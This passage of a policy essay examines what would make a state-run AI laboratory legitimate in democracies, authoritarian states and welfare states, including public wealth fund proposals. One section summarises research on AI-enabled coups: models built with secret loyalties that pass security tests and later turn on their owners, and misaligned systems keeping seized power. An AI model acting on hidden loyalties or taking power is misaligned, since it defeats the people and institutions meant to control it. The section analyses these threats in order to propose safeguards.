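| Statutory mandate | A public law states the programme's purposes, names the body in charge and says who may order the use of a model |
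| Legislative budget control | Parliament votes the money regularly, and the programme cannot continue on other income if parliament refuses |
| Judicial review | People harmed by a decision can bring a case, and the judge can see the classified evidence |
| Public reasons | The programme publishes its rules for training, release and use in advance, and explains major decisions by reference to them |
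| Protected dissent | Staff can refuse unlawful orders and report them to parliament or a court without losing their jobs |
| Limits on domestic use | The law lists what agencies may do with the models to the country's own people, and an outside body inspects the records |
| End date or renewal vote | The programme's powers lapse on a fixed date unless parliament votes for them again |

Christiano's account most strongly supports the mandate, the budget and the renewal vote, since these keep the decisions with people who have an equal say. The limits on domestic use follow both from his argument about rights and from Lazar's view that the powerful should have no more power than their purpose needs. The requirement to give public reasons comes mainly from Lazar. Raz would add competence, because a laboratory that met all seven conditions but tested its models badly would have little claim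 on the hospitals' obedience.

Some of the conditions need adapting to AI. Budget control is usually parliament's strongest check, but a laboratory that sells access to its models could earn enough to do without public money, so the law would have to require that income to go to the treasury. A fixed renewal date may also come too late. A parliament that founded the laboratory to produce translation software has not authorised a model that can break into computer networks, even if the laboratory developed that model from the translation software within a year. The law could require a new vote whenever a model crosses a stated capability threshold, as well as every few years.

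For Christiano, the case for judicial review is practical and depends on whether courts reliably strike down laws that violate public equality and leave other laws alone. He is not sure that American courts do both. A court reviewing the laboratory would be further handicapped because it would depend on the government for its evidence. Christiano also thinks that something is lost whenever a court has to correct a parliament, because a court's ruling can never have the equality of a democratic decision. So judicial review can stop an abuse by the laboratory, but it cannot make up for parliament's failure to debate the law that founded it.

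Existing arrangements meet the conditions unevenly. When the US Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946, it at least provided a statutory mandate. The Fable 5 restriction of 2026, which officials and companies improvised, would fail the condition of public reasons. OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI a statutory basis and congressional funding, require yearly outside audits of large developers, and protect their employees from retaliation for reporting severe risks. These measures are useful when a government regulates private firms. If the government ran the laboratory itself, CAISI would offer less protection, because a president could dismiss the heads of both CAISI and the laboratory.

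### Secrecy

The laboratory needs some secrecy to protect its weights, but Lazar's argument implies that secrecy can undermine its authority. He compares authorising a government with consenting to another person's actions. Consent is doubtful if you do not know what you are consenting to, and you cannot withdraw it if you do not know that it is in force. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret lottery and keeps no record. None can prove their appointment, so the townspeople have no reason to obey them, and in Lazar's view the town has failed to give them authority.

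Citizens can authorise a programme without knowing everything about it. Voters do not know where their country's submarines are, but they know that the submarines exist, what they are for and who may order them to fire. Similarly, an AI programme can keep its model weights, defences and intelligence about rivals secret under a public rule that allows it. But its existence, purposes, chain of command and kinds of domestic use have to be public, because voters who do not know these things have not authorised anything in particular.

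Deciding whether to disclose capabilities is harder. If the laboratory's newest model can break into most computer systems, announcing this would show rivals what is possible and might speed up their work. But if the laboratory conceals it, parliament will misunderstand what kind of programme it is renewing.

Lazar proposes explaining such matters to elected representatives in a secure setting. In his example, an army that uses AI against an enemy owes the enemy no explanation. But it acts in the name of its own citizens and with their resources, so it must explain itself to the representatives they trust with oversight. He insists that the demand for explanation is no weaker in this case.

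The solution works only if the representatives can evaluate what they learn and act on it. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney about a secret surveillance programme on which officials had briefed him. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, that the security rules prevented him from consulting his staff, and that he therefore could not evaluate the programme. The public learned of his letter more than two years later. A committee overseeing the laboratory would have the same difficulty with a more technical subject. To do better, it would need its own cleared experts, the right to question researchers without their managers present, and the power to cut off funding or bring the matter before a closed session of the whole parliament.

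Even then, voters could not tell whether the members had asked good questions, and would have to trust the committee much as it trusts the laboratory. This would only partly meet Lazar's requirement that competent citizens be able to judge for themselves. He can accept that because he treats legitimacy as a matter of degree.

Delayed disclosure could fill some of the gap. Officials have an incentive to have good reasons for their decisions if they know that the public will read those reasons within their careers, or at least their lifetimes. The United States usually declassifies historically valuable records automatically after 25 years, with exemptions, but by then the model would be obsolete and the officials retired. To help voters, the laboratory would have to publish before the next renewal vote. Delay is also acceptable only for decisions that someone can later correct, as when a government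 repays people whom it wrongly accused of taking too much in benefits. No government can recall model weights once they have spread. Irreversible decisions therefore need approval from outside the executive before they take effect, even if the people who approve them must do so in secret.

### AI-enabled coups

A seizure of power is the extreme case of a decision that nobody can correct afterwards. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy, argued in a 2025 paper that advanced AI could let a very small group carry one out, even in an established democracy. Davidson discussed the paper at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview that begins with how people stage coups without AI. The argument has four steps:

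1. Anyone who wants to seize power needs the help of many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers. Their refusal can stop a leader whom the law alone would not.
2. As AI becomes able to do these people's work, governments will have ordinary reasons to replace them, such as cost, speed and the fear that rivals will do it first.
3. AI systems do not necessarily share the loyalties of the people they replace. They may obey whoever controls their training or instructions.
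4. The leader can then act without the people whose refusal used to matter.

The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of government might openly replace staff with systems that are loyal to him personally. The head of an AI project might build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots passed every security test and later turned on the government that bought them. Or a few officials might keep exclusive access to systems far better than any human at hacking, persuasion, weapons design and strategy, and use them to gain power gradually. The second danger applies to private laboratories as much as to public ones, so the argument is not a general reason to leave AI with companies. But a state laboratory brings the models closer to the army and the police. And if it has absorbed its competitors, no independent developer has similarly strong models to detect or resist the attempt.

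Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to adopt rules against such misuse and enforce them even on their own leaders. They also want developers to check their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the best ones with several parties. They ask governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise frontier projects more closely and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

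Their argument also exposes a weakness in the conditions above. A law that protects dissenting staff is useless once no staff remain. The programme would then have to keep people in certain posts, such as those that control weapons or make arrests, or train its models to refuse unlawful orders. A model has some advantages over a soldier here, because nobody can bribe or threaten it. But a leader who wants a human army's support has to win over thousands of people, whereas one change in training could remove the refusal from every copy of a model. The safeguard would therefore be only as reliable as the control over training. It would also be difficult to apply in a crisis, when both sides usually claim to be acting lawfully.

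The fourth step may be a long way off, because a prime minister with obedient software and a human army still needs the soldiers to cooperate. This is a good reason to doubt that such a coup is imminent, but a weaker reason to wait, since governments would hand over the work gradually and each handover could look harmless. A slow takeover through hacking and persuasion might also depend less on robots. No such coup has ever happened, so nobody can estimate its likelihood from past cases.

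The safeguards also have drawbacks. Sharing access to the best models makes theft easier, and a government that merges its laboratories for security can no longer choose between independent suppliers. A state that takes both theft and coups seriously would have to accept some extra risk of one to reduce the other.

A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong gave a reason to think that a human coup would increase the risk of AI escaping human control, which some people might consider the greater danger. People who used AI to take over a country would have to trust it with that power, and could not easily use other humans to keep it under control. Misaligned systems might then keep the power for themselves. The commenter accepted that handing power back to the plotters would be some evidence that the systems were under control, but that evidence would arrive after the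 country had lost its democracy.

### People abroad

A country's voters and courts do little to protect foreigners, whom its laboratory may affect just as much. The laboratory could read their messages, or its government could decide whether they may have the technology. One of Belfield's proposals, a Secure Chips Agreement based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar a country from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agency would also promote research, access to AI and the sharing of benefits, which gives other countries a reason to join. But people in a country that stayed out would suffer the consequences of rules they had no part in making.

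Rawls's principle gives foreigners little help because it concerns the members of a single society, which he treats as closed. Lazar thinks anyone whose freedom the system restricts should get an explanation, but that explanations are owed primarily to the political community that authorises the power. In his military example, the army need not explain itself to the people it harms because they are adversaries. Most foreigners whose messages the laboratory might read are not adversaries, and his argument does not settle what the laboratory owes them.

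Christiano thinks people should have an equal vote when their stakes are roughly equal. He thinks this is often the case within modern states because their members live in a "common world", where nearly all of each person's basic interests are connected with everyone else's. A foreigner may have a large stake in the laboratory's models but none in the country's schools and courts. That counts against giving her an equal vote in national elections, but it doesn't follow that she should have no influence over the laboratory.

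Lefkowitz (2016) argues that Christiano's principle explains how people should make common rules, but not when they must have them. He says Christiano therefore needs a version of the idea that affected interests count: people must submit to a common legal order if and only if this is necessary to prevent setbacks to their own or others' basic interest in judgement, roughly the interest in having one's views about justice respected. By that standard, whether frontier AI requires a common legal order depends on how powerful it becomes. A national laboratory that makes better office software would hardly require one, but a laboratory that could disable any other country's government probably would.

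As an alternative to both exclusion and global elections, Christiano sees advantages in what he calls a fair democratic association, in which democratic states make agreements with one another on fair terms. This suits AI better than a world parliament, which no major power would accept, but it poorly represents people under authoritarian governments. Fair terms are also difficult to reach when one state has the laboratory and another needs its models. The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that good outcomes alone cannot make the global governance of AI legitimate. In their view, it must also meet at least a democratic minimum, and much of the existing governance falls short.

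A national programme could partly meet these claims without giving foreigners a vote. Its founding law could limit what the laboratory may do to civilians abroad, let them complain to an independent body, and require consultation with other governments before decisions that would seriously affect their people. Citizens might still consider their government legitimate if it offered none of this, but their consent would not give it the right to demand obedience from anyone else.

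## Legitimacy in authoritarian states

Suppose a one-party state founds a National AI Laboratory. The party leader appoints the director, no court can overrule either of them, and newspapers may report only the laboratory's successes. The laboratory would fail most of the conditions that liberal theories set for legitimacy. Many citizens might still accept it, and some philosophers think such an institution could even have a right to their obedience.

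### Whether it can have the right to act

Christiano would deny that right, because he derives a state's authority from its members' equal say, and here nobody outside the party had a say. Other democratic theorists allow exceptions. In *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002), the American philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that a government needs democratic authorisation wherever the institutions for it are available. Where they are not, a government that protects basic rights reasonably well may be legitimate for the time being. A country that has just come out of a civil war might qualify. But a state with enough money, engineers and electricity to train frontier models can almost certainly organise an election, so the exception is unlikely to help the laboratory.

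Daniel A. Bell, a Canadian political theorist who has long taught in China, argues in *The China Model* (2015) that top leaders need not be elected. He defends political meritocracy, in which citizens elect local officials but the state chooses its highest leaders for ability and virtue, after testing them in lower posts. One of his reasons is that voters neglect people who cannot vote, such as foreigners and future generations. Both groups have a large stake in AI. His theory would support the laboratory only if the party actually promoted people on merit. Even then, success in governing a province is weak evidence that someone can judge whether a new model is safe. Bell counts legitimacy among the main problems of meritocracy, and suggests that such a government may eventually have to ask for its people's consent, perhaps in a referendum.

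On instrumental accounts, legitimacy depends only on results. The American philosopher Richard Arneson judges a form of government by whether it does better than the feasible alternatives at securing what people are morally entitled to. This would mean weighing the laboratory's medical discoveries against any persecution it made possible. But if newspapers may report only successes, nobody outside the party can assess the results, so even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to want a free press.

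### How rulers win acceptance

Political scientists who study why people obey authoritarian governments mostly set aside the moral question of whether they should. In *The three pillars of stability*, Gerschewski (2013) acknowledges the objection that "legitimate autocracy" is an oxymoron. He avoids it by studying only descriptive legitimacy, asking how governments gain support.

Governments seek that support with several kinds of claim. For *Identity, procedures and performance*, von Soest and Grauvogel (2017) contacted about 800 country experts and received 276 completed questionnaires on 98 countries that were not full democracies between 1991 and 2010. The experts rated from 0 to 5 how strongly each government relied on each of six claims. The table gives the averages for the 22 closed regimes, where no rival candidates compete for the top office in national elections. The survey did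 not cover AI, so the last two columns are inferences.

| Claim | Rating | What an AI programme could add | What its failure could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational myth: the rulers created or freed the state | 3.65 | A new chapter, such as freedom from foreign technology | Little, since the founding is in the past |
| Performance: the rulers bring prosperity and security | 3.48 | Growth, better services, stronger defence | A great deal, if people were expecting visible benefits |
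| Ideology: the official beliefs or the nation are superior | 3.38 | Apparent proof of that superiority | Embarrassment, which officials may blame on foreign hostility |
| Personalism: the leader is extraordinary | 3.14 | A triumph under the leader's name | His reputation, since he cannot easily blame a subordinate |
| Procedures: the rulers follow proper rules | 2.98 | Administration that looks impartial | Scandal, if officials rig the system |
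| International engagement: the country matters abroad | 2.17 | Summits, and models to share with friendly states | Standing, and perhaps dependence on foreign models |

Von Soest and Grauvogel conclude that closed regimes rely mainly on identity, meaning the founding myth, ideology and the person of the leader. But performance has the second-highest rating and is important in every type of regime they studied. The ratings measure what governments claim, not what people believe. Turkmenistan's government, for instance, boasted of providing free water and electricity while rationing both. One expert on China commented that economic success helps a regime only if the regime can present itself as the main cause. A regime can more easily claim credit for a state laboratory's success than for a private company's, but for the same reason its leader would find the laboratory's failure harder to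 disown.

*The Mandate of Heaven* (Roy, 2022) traces the Chinese idea that rulers must earn their position by results to the Zhou dynasty, which overthrew the Shang in the 11th century BC and claimed Heaven's approval. In a 2009 article on the same doctrine, the sociologist Zhao Dingxin argued that China's present government depends heavily on performance legitimacy and that this makes its position unstable. Citizens notice when the government breaks promises about performance, because these are concrete, but they can seldom check the promises of an ideology.

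The danger that a failed programme poses to a ruler depends partly on what people learn from it. VoxEU's *The changing dictatorships* sets out a theory in which citizens cannot observe a ruler's competence, so they infer it from their living standards and from what state and independent media tell them. If enough of them decide that he is incompetent, they revolt. A laboratory that missed a published goal would give them evidence of incompetence, while one that fell short of a vague aim such as "AI leadership" would give them much less. The commentary *Mandate from Heaven?* casts doubt on the idea that the Chinese party's survival depends on growth, but says its leaders have justified their rule by growth for so long that they believe it does. A leader who believed the same about AI would have a strong reason to keep funding a failing programme or to hide its results.

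Public support is only one of Gerschewski's three pillars of a stable autocracy. The others are repression, which stops opponents from organising, and co-optation, which ties powerful people such as generals and business owners to the ruler. An AI programme could strengthen all three. It could inspire public pride, much as North Korea's rulers use their nuclear ambitions to do. It could also help the police watch opponents, and the ruler could reward the elite with contracts, chips and senior posts.

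If the programme failed, the ruler could lose support from each group. East Germany's government came under pressure in the 1970s to deliver results instead of utopian promises, and its failure to do so contributed to its collapse. The police might be left with an expensive system they could not trust, and members of the elite who had counted on the income might look for another patron. If the programme succeeded, the person who runs the best models could become a rival to the ruler. Burma's military rulers handled a similar problem by giving officers separate domains that were profitable enough to keep them loyal but too small to make any of them dominant. A single centralised laboratory would be hard to divide in that way.

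Gerschewski supports his framework with examples rather than a systematic test. According to *Legitimation, cooptation, and repression and the survival of electoral autocracies*, an earlier study found that the framework explained only a limited amount about autocracies with competitive elections. It is more useful for listing what a ruler has to maintain than for predicting which rulers will lose power.

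Rulers may also respond to failure in opposite ways. In *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990), the Canadian economist Ronald Wintrobe compared two extreme types of dictator. He argued that a "tin-pot" dictator, who wants just enough power to live in luxury, represses people more when the economy does badly, while a totalitarian ruler, who wants as much power as possible, represses them less. If the same logic applies to a failed AI programme, some rulers would use any monitoring tools it had produced to repress the public more.

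### How fear hides what people think

A ruler who relies on acceptance has to know whether he has it. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, uses the example of the emperor Nero, who entered music contests and received every prize. His audiences' applause could not tell him whether he played well. The problem develops in four steps:

1. The ruler punishes people who criticise him.
2. People who dislike him therefore praise him or stay silent.
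3. Praise now comes from friends and enemies alike, so it reveals little about how many of each he has.
4. He cannot tell when discontent is dangerous, and so the more people fear him, the less secure he is.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, accept the first three steps but show with a formal model that the fourth does not always follow. Let *p* be the probability that the ruler is popular, before the public has expressed any view. People always show support for a popular ruler, and they show support for an unpopular one with probability *q*, which rises with repression. After a display of support, the probability that the ruler is popular is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). If *p* is 0.4, the display raises this probability to 0.87 under mild repression (with *q* at, say, 0.1), but only to 0.43 under harsh repression (with *q* at, say, 0.9).

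But repression also makes the security forces easier to mobilise, because they are already trained and paid. In the model, a very repressive ruler mobilises them whatever he hears, and survives without knowing what people think. A mildly repressive ruler can trust that applause is sincere. The ruler in between is in the most danger, because he may bet that the applause is sincere while his opponents bet the opposite. Gehlbach and colleagues give the example of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, who expected cheers from a crowd in Bucharest in December 1989. The crowd jeered, and he was executed four days later. Their result assumes that mobilisation always works, but in Romania the army changed sides.

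AI monitoring could help a ruler learn what people conceal in public but may reveal in private messages, payments and movements, but it also changes how they behave. A state that ran a popular chatbot, for example, would see questions that its citizens would never ask an official, at least until they realised that the state was reading them. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* describes an "authoritarian data problem", in which more repression leaves less useful information in the data from which the AI learns. Yang tested this argument against quantitative data, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) applies it to Chinese censorship systems, which may fail to recognise dissent because people have already stopped expressing it openly. Autocracies can partly make up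 for the missing information with foreign data. Yang's *The Authoritarian Data Problem* points out that data from democracies, where people speak more freely, can improve the AI that autocracies use for repression.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) adds the argument that false alarms make a perfect police state mathematically impossible. If a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and classifies 99% of people correctly, it will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. This does rule out a perfect police state, but a police force that can narrow a million people down to 10,000 has made its search a hundred times easier. The argument also concerns the search for individuals, whereas Wintrobe's ruler wants to know the mood of the whole population.

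For that purpose, distorted reporting is the more serious problem. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials may hide incidents when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when they want vigilance. The software then turns both kinds of distortion into precise-looking figures. Monitoring is therefore most useful to a ruler for finding and following people he already suspects and much less useful for learning what everyone else thinks, though it may make him wrongly confident that he knows.

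Fear could hide the laboratory's own results in the same way. An engineer who discovers that a prestigious model is unsafe, or simply worse than a foreign one, has to decide whether to tell a director who has promised the leader a triumph. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* uses a formal model to suggest that this problem gets worse with time. Repression protects the ruler for the moment but makes losing power later more dangerous for him, so he chooses subordinates more for loyalty and less for competence, and makes worse decisions.

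### How monitoring can replace consent

Rulers have traditionally needed some consent because coercing everyone costs too much. A government might keep a district quiet either by improving its schools and wages or by hiring informers. As long as informers are expensive, improving the schools may be cheaper. AI makes surveillance cheaper because software can read messages and track faces, work that would otherwise take thousands of employees. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (Friend, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that take in huge amounts of data and make decisions with no human involved. Once watching the district costs less than satisfying it, the government can neglect the schools and still prevent unrest.

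The absence of protest does not prove, to outsiders or to the ruler, that people accept the regime, because a frightened district can be as quiet as a satisfied one. Gerschewski says that researchers who use protests to measure discontent must allow for repression. Monitoring can silence people even when it works poorly. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people censor themselves because they might be watched, whether or not anyone is watching.

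Protest under heavy surveillance is more informative, because people take a risk by protesting. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites China Dissent Monitor figures in which incidents of public dissent in China have continued to rise as digital control has deepened. The paper acknowledges that there might have been even more dissent without that control. In Iran, street cameras that identified women without headscarves did not end the disobedience, and the government survived the mass protests of January 2026 through extreme violence. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that more than 30,000 people may have died.

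These cases suggest that monitoring only partly replaces consent, and that a government may still need people willing to shoot. China's system also depends on neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations that existed long before the software. Carrozza and colleagues therefore expect AI to make the greatest difference in countries that are becoming authoritarian and have no such network, because these countries can now buy much of the technology ready-made.

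### What an authoritarian programme could achieve by its own standards

A government that claims to rule by results can publish targets with deadlines for its AI laboratory and let outside engineers measure whether the models meet them. If it claims to promote on merit, it can choose a director who understands the technology. It can also follow its own rules. During the Covid pandemic, Chinese authorities gave people a green, yellow or red health code that determined whether they could travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. This was an abuse even by the government's own account of what the codes were for. A leader could forbid such abuses, and let people appeal against wrong classifications, without endangering his power.

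A dictator could not convincingly promise to obey the same rules himself. According to the Independent Institute's review of Wintrobe's book, there is no easy way to punish a dictator who breaks his pledges. Any court that could stop the laboratory from tracking his rivals, and any body that protected the engineers who reported the tracking, would have to be independent of him.

Performance legitimacy also implies that a ruler who holds his position because of good results should lose it when results are bad. Most authoritarian governments refuse to accept this, though the old Chinese doctrine did allow people to rebel against a ruler who had lost Heaven's approval. A government that forbids its citizens to judge its results, or to replace it when those results are bad, does not meet the standard by which it claims to rule. Bell's referendum could show real consent, but only if opponents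 were free to campaign and the government would give up power if it lost, and a government that accepted those terms would already have given up much of what makes it authoritarian.

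## Legitimacy in welfare states

Democratic governments also depend partly on results for their support, but their voters can dispute those results and vote the government out. In a welfare state, many of the results voters care about concern distribution. Citizens pay high taxes, tell officials about their earnings and illnesses, and accept wide state powers over work and business. In return they expect security in sickness, unemployment and old age, and a fair share of what the country produces. This adds a distributive test to the liberal ones. The National AI Laboratory could have a sound founding law, open procedures and an excellent model, and still lose public support if the model replaced thousands of office workers while a few contractors kept the income.

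### What counts as a fair share

In *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990), the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen compared how far people in 18 rich countries could keep an acceptable standard of living without selling their labour. He called this decommodification. He scored each country's 1980 pensions, sickness pay and unemployment benefits by how generous they were, how easily people qualified and how many people they covered. Sweden scored 39.1, West Germany 27.7 and the United States 13.8.

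These countries illustrate his three types. Liberal welfare states such as the United States give modest benefits, mostly to people who can prove they are poor, and leave the rest to the market. Conservative ones such as Germany insure people through their occupations and tie benefits to past earnings, which preserves differences in status. Social democratic ones such as Sweden try to give everyone the same good services and generous benefits. Countries mix the types in practice. When Lyle Scruggs and James Allan recalculated the scores in 2006, they found less support for three distinct groups.

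The types still help explain why people disagree about fairness. Suppose a bank clerk and a freelance translator both lose their work to the laboratory's model. A liberal state would offer each modest help once their savings ran low. A conservative state would pay the clerk a proportion of her old salary but might pay the translator little, because he had never paid into the insurance scheme. A social democratic state would try to retrain and support both on the same terms. Compensation in proportion to lost wages would therefore look fair to many Germans, while Swedes might object that it gives more money to people who were already better off.

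The Swedish political scientist Bo Rothstein argued in *Creating Political Legitimacy* (2009) that legitimacy depends more on impartial administration than on elections. People vote rarely, and a single vote seldom changes anything, whereas a biased police officer or benefits official can ruin someone's life. Rothstein and Jan Teorell define impartiality as carrying out a law without considering anything about a person that the law has not specified in advance. Universal benefits make impartiality easier because officials have less to investigate and less discretion to abuse.

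An accurate predictive model can still violate this definition, because it may rely on characteristics that no law mentions. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model that counted foreign nationality against applicants for childcare benefit, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. But impartiality alone does not satisfy the distributive test, because officials could impartially apply an unfair law, such as one that gave all the laboratory's income to its contractors.

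In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a government that manages the economy also takes the blame when the economy fails. It has to keep businesses profitable and voters satisfied out of the same limited revenue. If expectations grow faster than the government's means of meeting them, voters may stop supporting the political system itself. Rich democracies have since cut benefits many times, and voters have usually replaced the government rather than the political system, so Habermas overestimated how easily such a crisis develops.

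His argument is more useful as a warning about promises. A government that told every household to expect an AI dividend would face anger if the payments stopped. People would also hold it responsible for redundancies they had previously blamed on private companies, especially if it owned half of the company whose software replaced the workers.

### Four conditions for an AI programme

These theories support four conditions for a state AI programme, in addition to the liberal ones.

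Everyone should be able to use publicly funded models, on published terms and without having to prove need. The laboratory could still give hospitals priority over people making holiday videos, provided the same rule applied to everybody. Some European governments fund public models partly to secure this kind of access.

The public should also have a legal right to part of the income, through shares, royalties or taxes. If a company or minister can decide each year whether to pay, people cannot rely on the money.

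Workers whose jobs disappear need more than this general share. A $1,000 annual payment would be welcome to someone who kept her job but would hardly help someone who had lost a $45,000 salary. Displaced workers need an income while they look for work, training that employers value, and help that starts before their savings run out.

Unions and employers should have a voice in the programme, because they know which jobs are changing and will have to carry out many of its decisions. German law already gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, although shareholders can choose the chair, who has a casting vote. But established unions and employers mainly represent people who already have secure positions, so freelancers, new firms and young people looking for their first job would need seats of their own.

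### Proposals for a public share

The American proposals of 2026 focus on income and ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the most ambitious one, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), on 2 June and introduced it in the Senate on 18 June. It would create a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, to hold half of every large American AI company through what Sanders calls a one-time 50% tax on their stock.

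Companies would pay the tax in new shares. Under the bill, a company with one billion shares would create another billion and hand them to the Treasury. Existing owners would keep all their shares, but a 10% stake would become 5%. The government would receive half of each class of share, so founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes. A company that later sold new shares to investors, or paid staff in shares, would also have to give the fund an equal number for free. That would make it much more expensive for a young company to raise money.

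The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI services, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics, so it would reach far beyond the frontier laboratories. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest. Google's owner, Alphabet, would have to separate AI from a search engine that depends on it.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and appoint directors, who could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit. One member would represent labour, but none would represent employers. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, describes the nominees as coming from a bipartisan list. In the bill, however, the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House write all the lists.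 A party that controlled both chambers would therefore control every nomination, although no more than four members could belong to the same party. Congress would decide how to divide the fund's payout between direct payments and services such as health care and housing. The bill contains no separate scheme for displaced workers and no right to use the models.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Columbia Gorge News found that it had no cosponsors when Sanders published it. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Sanders could then reintroduce it in the next Congress, which the Democrats will control.

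President Trump has supported the general idea without proposing terms. On 5 June he told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and said, "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By 1 October he had said only that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). None of the government holdings that CBS News listed late in the year is in a frontier laboratory. Trump also ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a national wealth fund, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that an executive order cannot create one.

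OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggested a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026, before either politician had spoken. The fund would buy a wide range of long-term assets, in AI companies and the rest of the economy, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. According to The Decoder, the paper does not explain where the fund would get its money. The paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", while Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* dismisses them as marketing. The 5% government stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, 2026) would be more concrete, but no agreement has followed.

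Kalash wants the state to be a passive owner. He suggests stakes of perhaps 1% to 5%, held by a separate fund with limited or no voting rights. The fund could pay for public compute, retraining, and AI access for schools and small businesses, or send citizens a dividend. His plan is the only one of these to name access and retraining as uses for the money. He sees a possible start in India, where the government may take a small stake in Sarvam AI in return for public support. His plan so far exists only as an essay, and it gives unions and employers no formal role.

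Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund inside the company, if its shareholders approve. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* notes that the fund's legal form gives Anthropic more control and requires less disclosure than a charitable foundation would. The fund may do a great deal of good, but it does not meet the condition on income, because the company would choose who benefits and nobody could claim a share by right.

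### Norway and Alaska

Sanders's precedents are the oil funds of Norway and Alaska. Norway's government invests its oil revenue abroad through a fund worth $2.3 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. The money helps to pay for public services and is not sent to citizens as cheques. Under its spending rule, the government may over time use only the fund's expected real return, about 3% a year. The Alaska Permanent Fund holds over $89 billion, according to Sanders's summary of the bill, and pays each eligible resident the same dividend. Norway's approach therefore suits a social democratic welfare state, while Alaska makes a universal payment in an otherwise liberal one.

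DeHaven objects that both funds began with resources their governments already owned or controlled, so neither state had to take the wealth from a company's owners. Sanders, like Jacobin, justifies his tax on the grounds that developers trained their models on collective work. That is a reasonable argument for some kind of payment, but it doesn't show why the right share is half. It also supports paying people outside the United States, since people all over the world wrote the books and computer code, but Sanders's dividend would go only to Americans.

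The funds also differ in what they own. Norway's fund spreads its money over thousands of companies and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any of them. The American fund would hold half of many companies in one industry. This concentration has an advantage, because the fund would be richest if AI succeeded, which is also when the most workers might need help. If AI disappointed investors, the dividend would shrink, but fewer people would have lost their jobs to AI. The advantage would disappear if a fall in AI shares caused a general recession.

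Alaska also shows that a dividend can be an unreliable source of income. It paid $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The amount varies with political decisions as well as the fund's returns. Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could, because the dividend depends on the annual budget like other spending. Sanders's bill would leave the American dividend dependent on Congress in the same way.

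### What a stake would pay

The yearly payment per person is the company's value multiplied by the public's share and the yearly payout rate, then divided by the population. Suppose the government owns 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, the payout is 5% a year and the country has 340 million people. The stake is worth $50 billion and pays $2.5 billion a year, or about $7 per person. The table compares this with Sanders's estimate for his fund and with the two oil funds, assuming populations of 5.6 million for Norway and 740,000 for Alaska.

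| Fund | Value | Value per resident | Yearly payout per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of one $1 trillion company | $50 billion | $147 | $7 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030, at 5% |
| Alaska | $89 billion | $120,000 | $1,000 in 2025 |
| Norway | $2.3 trillion | $411,000 | $12,300 at 3%, through the budget |

The government would need 5% stakes in companies worth $136 trillion to pay everyone $1,000 at the same rate. Sanders's estimate implies that the companies he would tax are worth about $14 trillion. Small stakes can give the public a symbolic share of AI, and perhaps money for retraining, but they cannot provide a meaningful income for everyone.

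Even the $1,030 is optimistic. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would have to come mainly from dividends. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends in total, and several of them still lose money. If they paid dividends of 1% of their value, each American would receive about $206.

### A shareholder that also regulates

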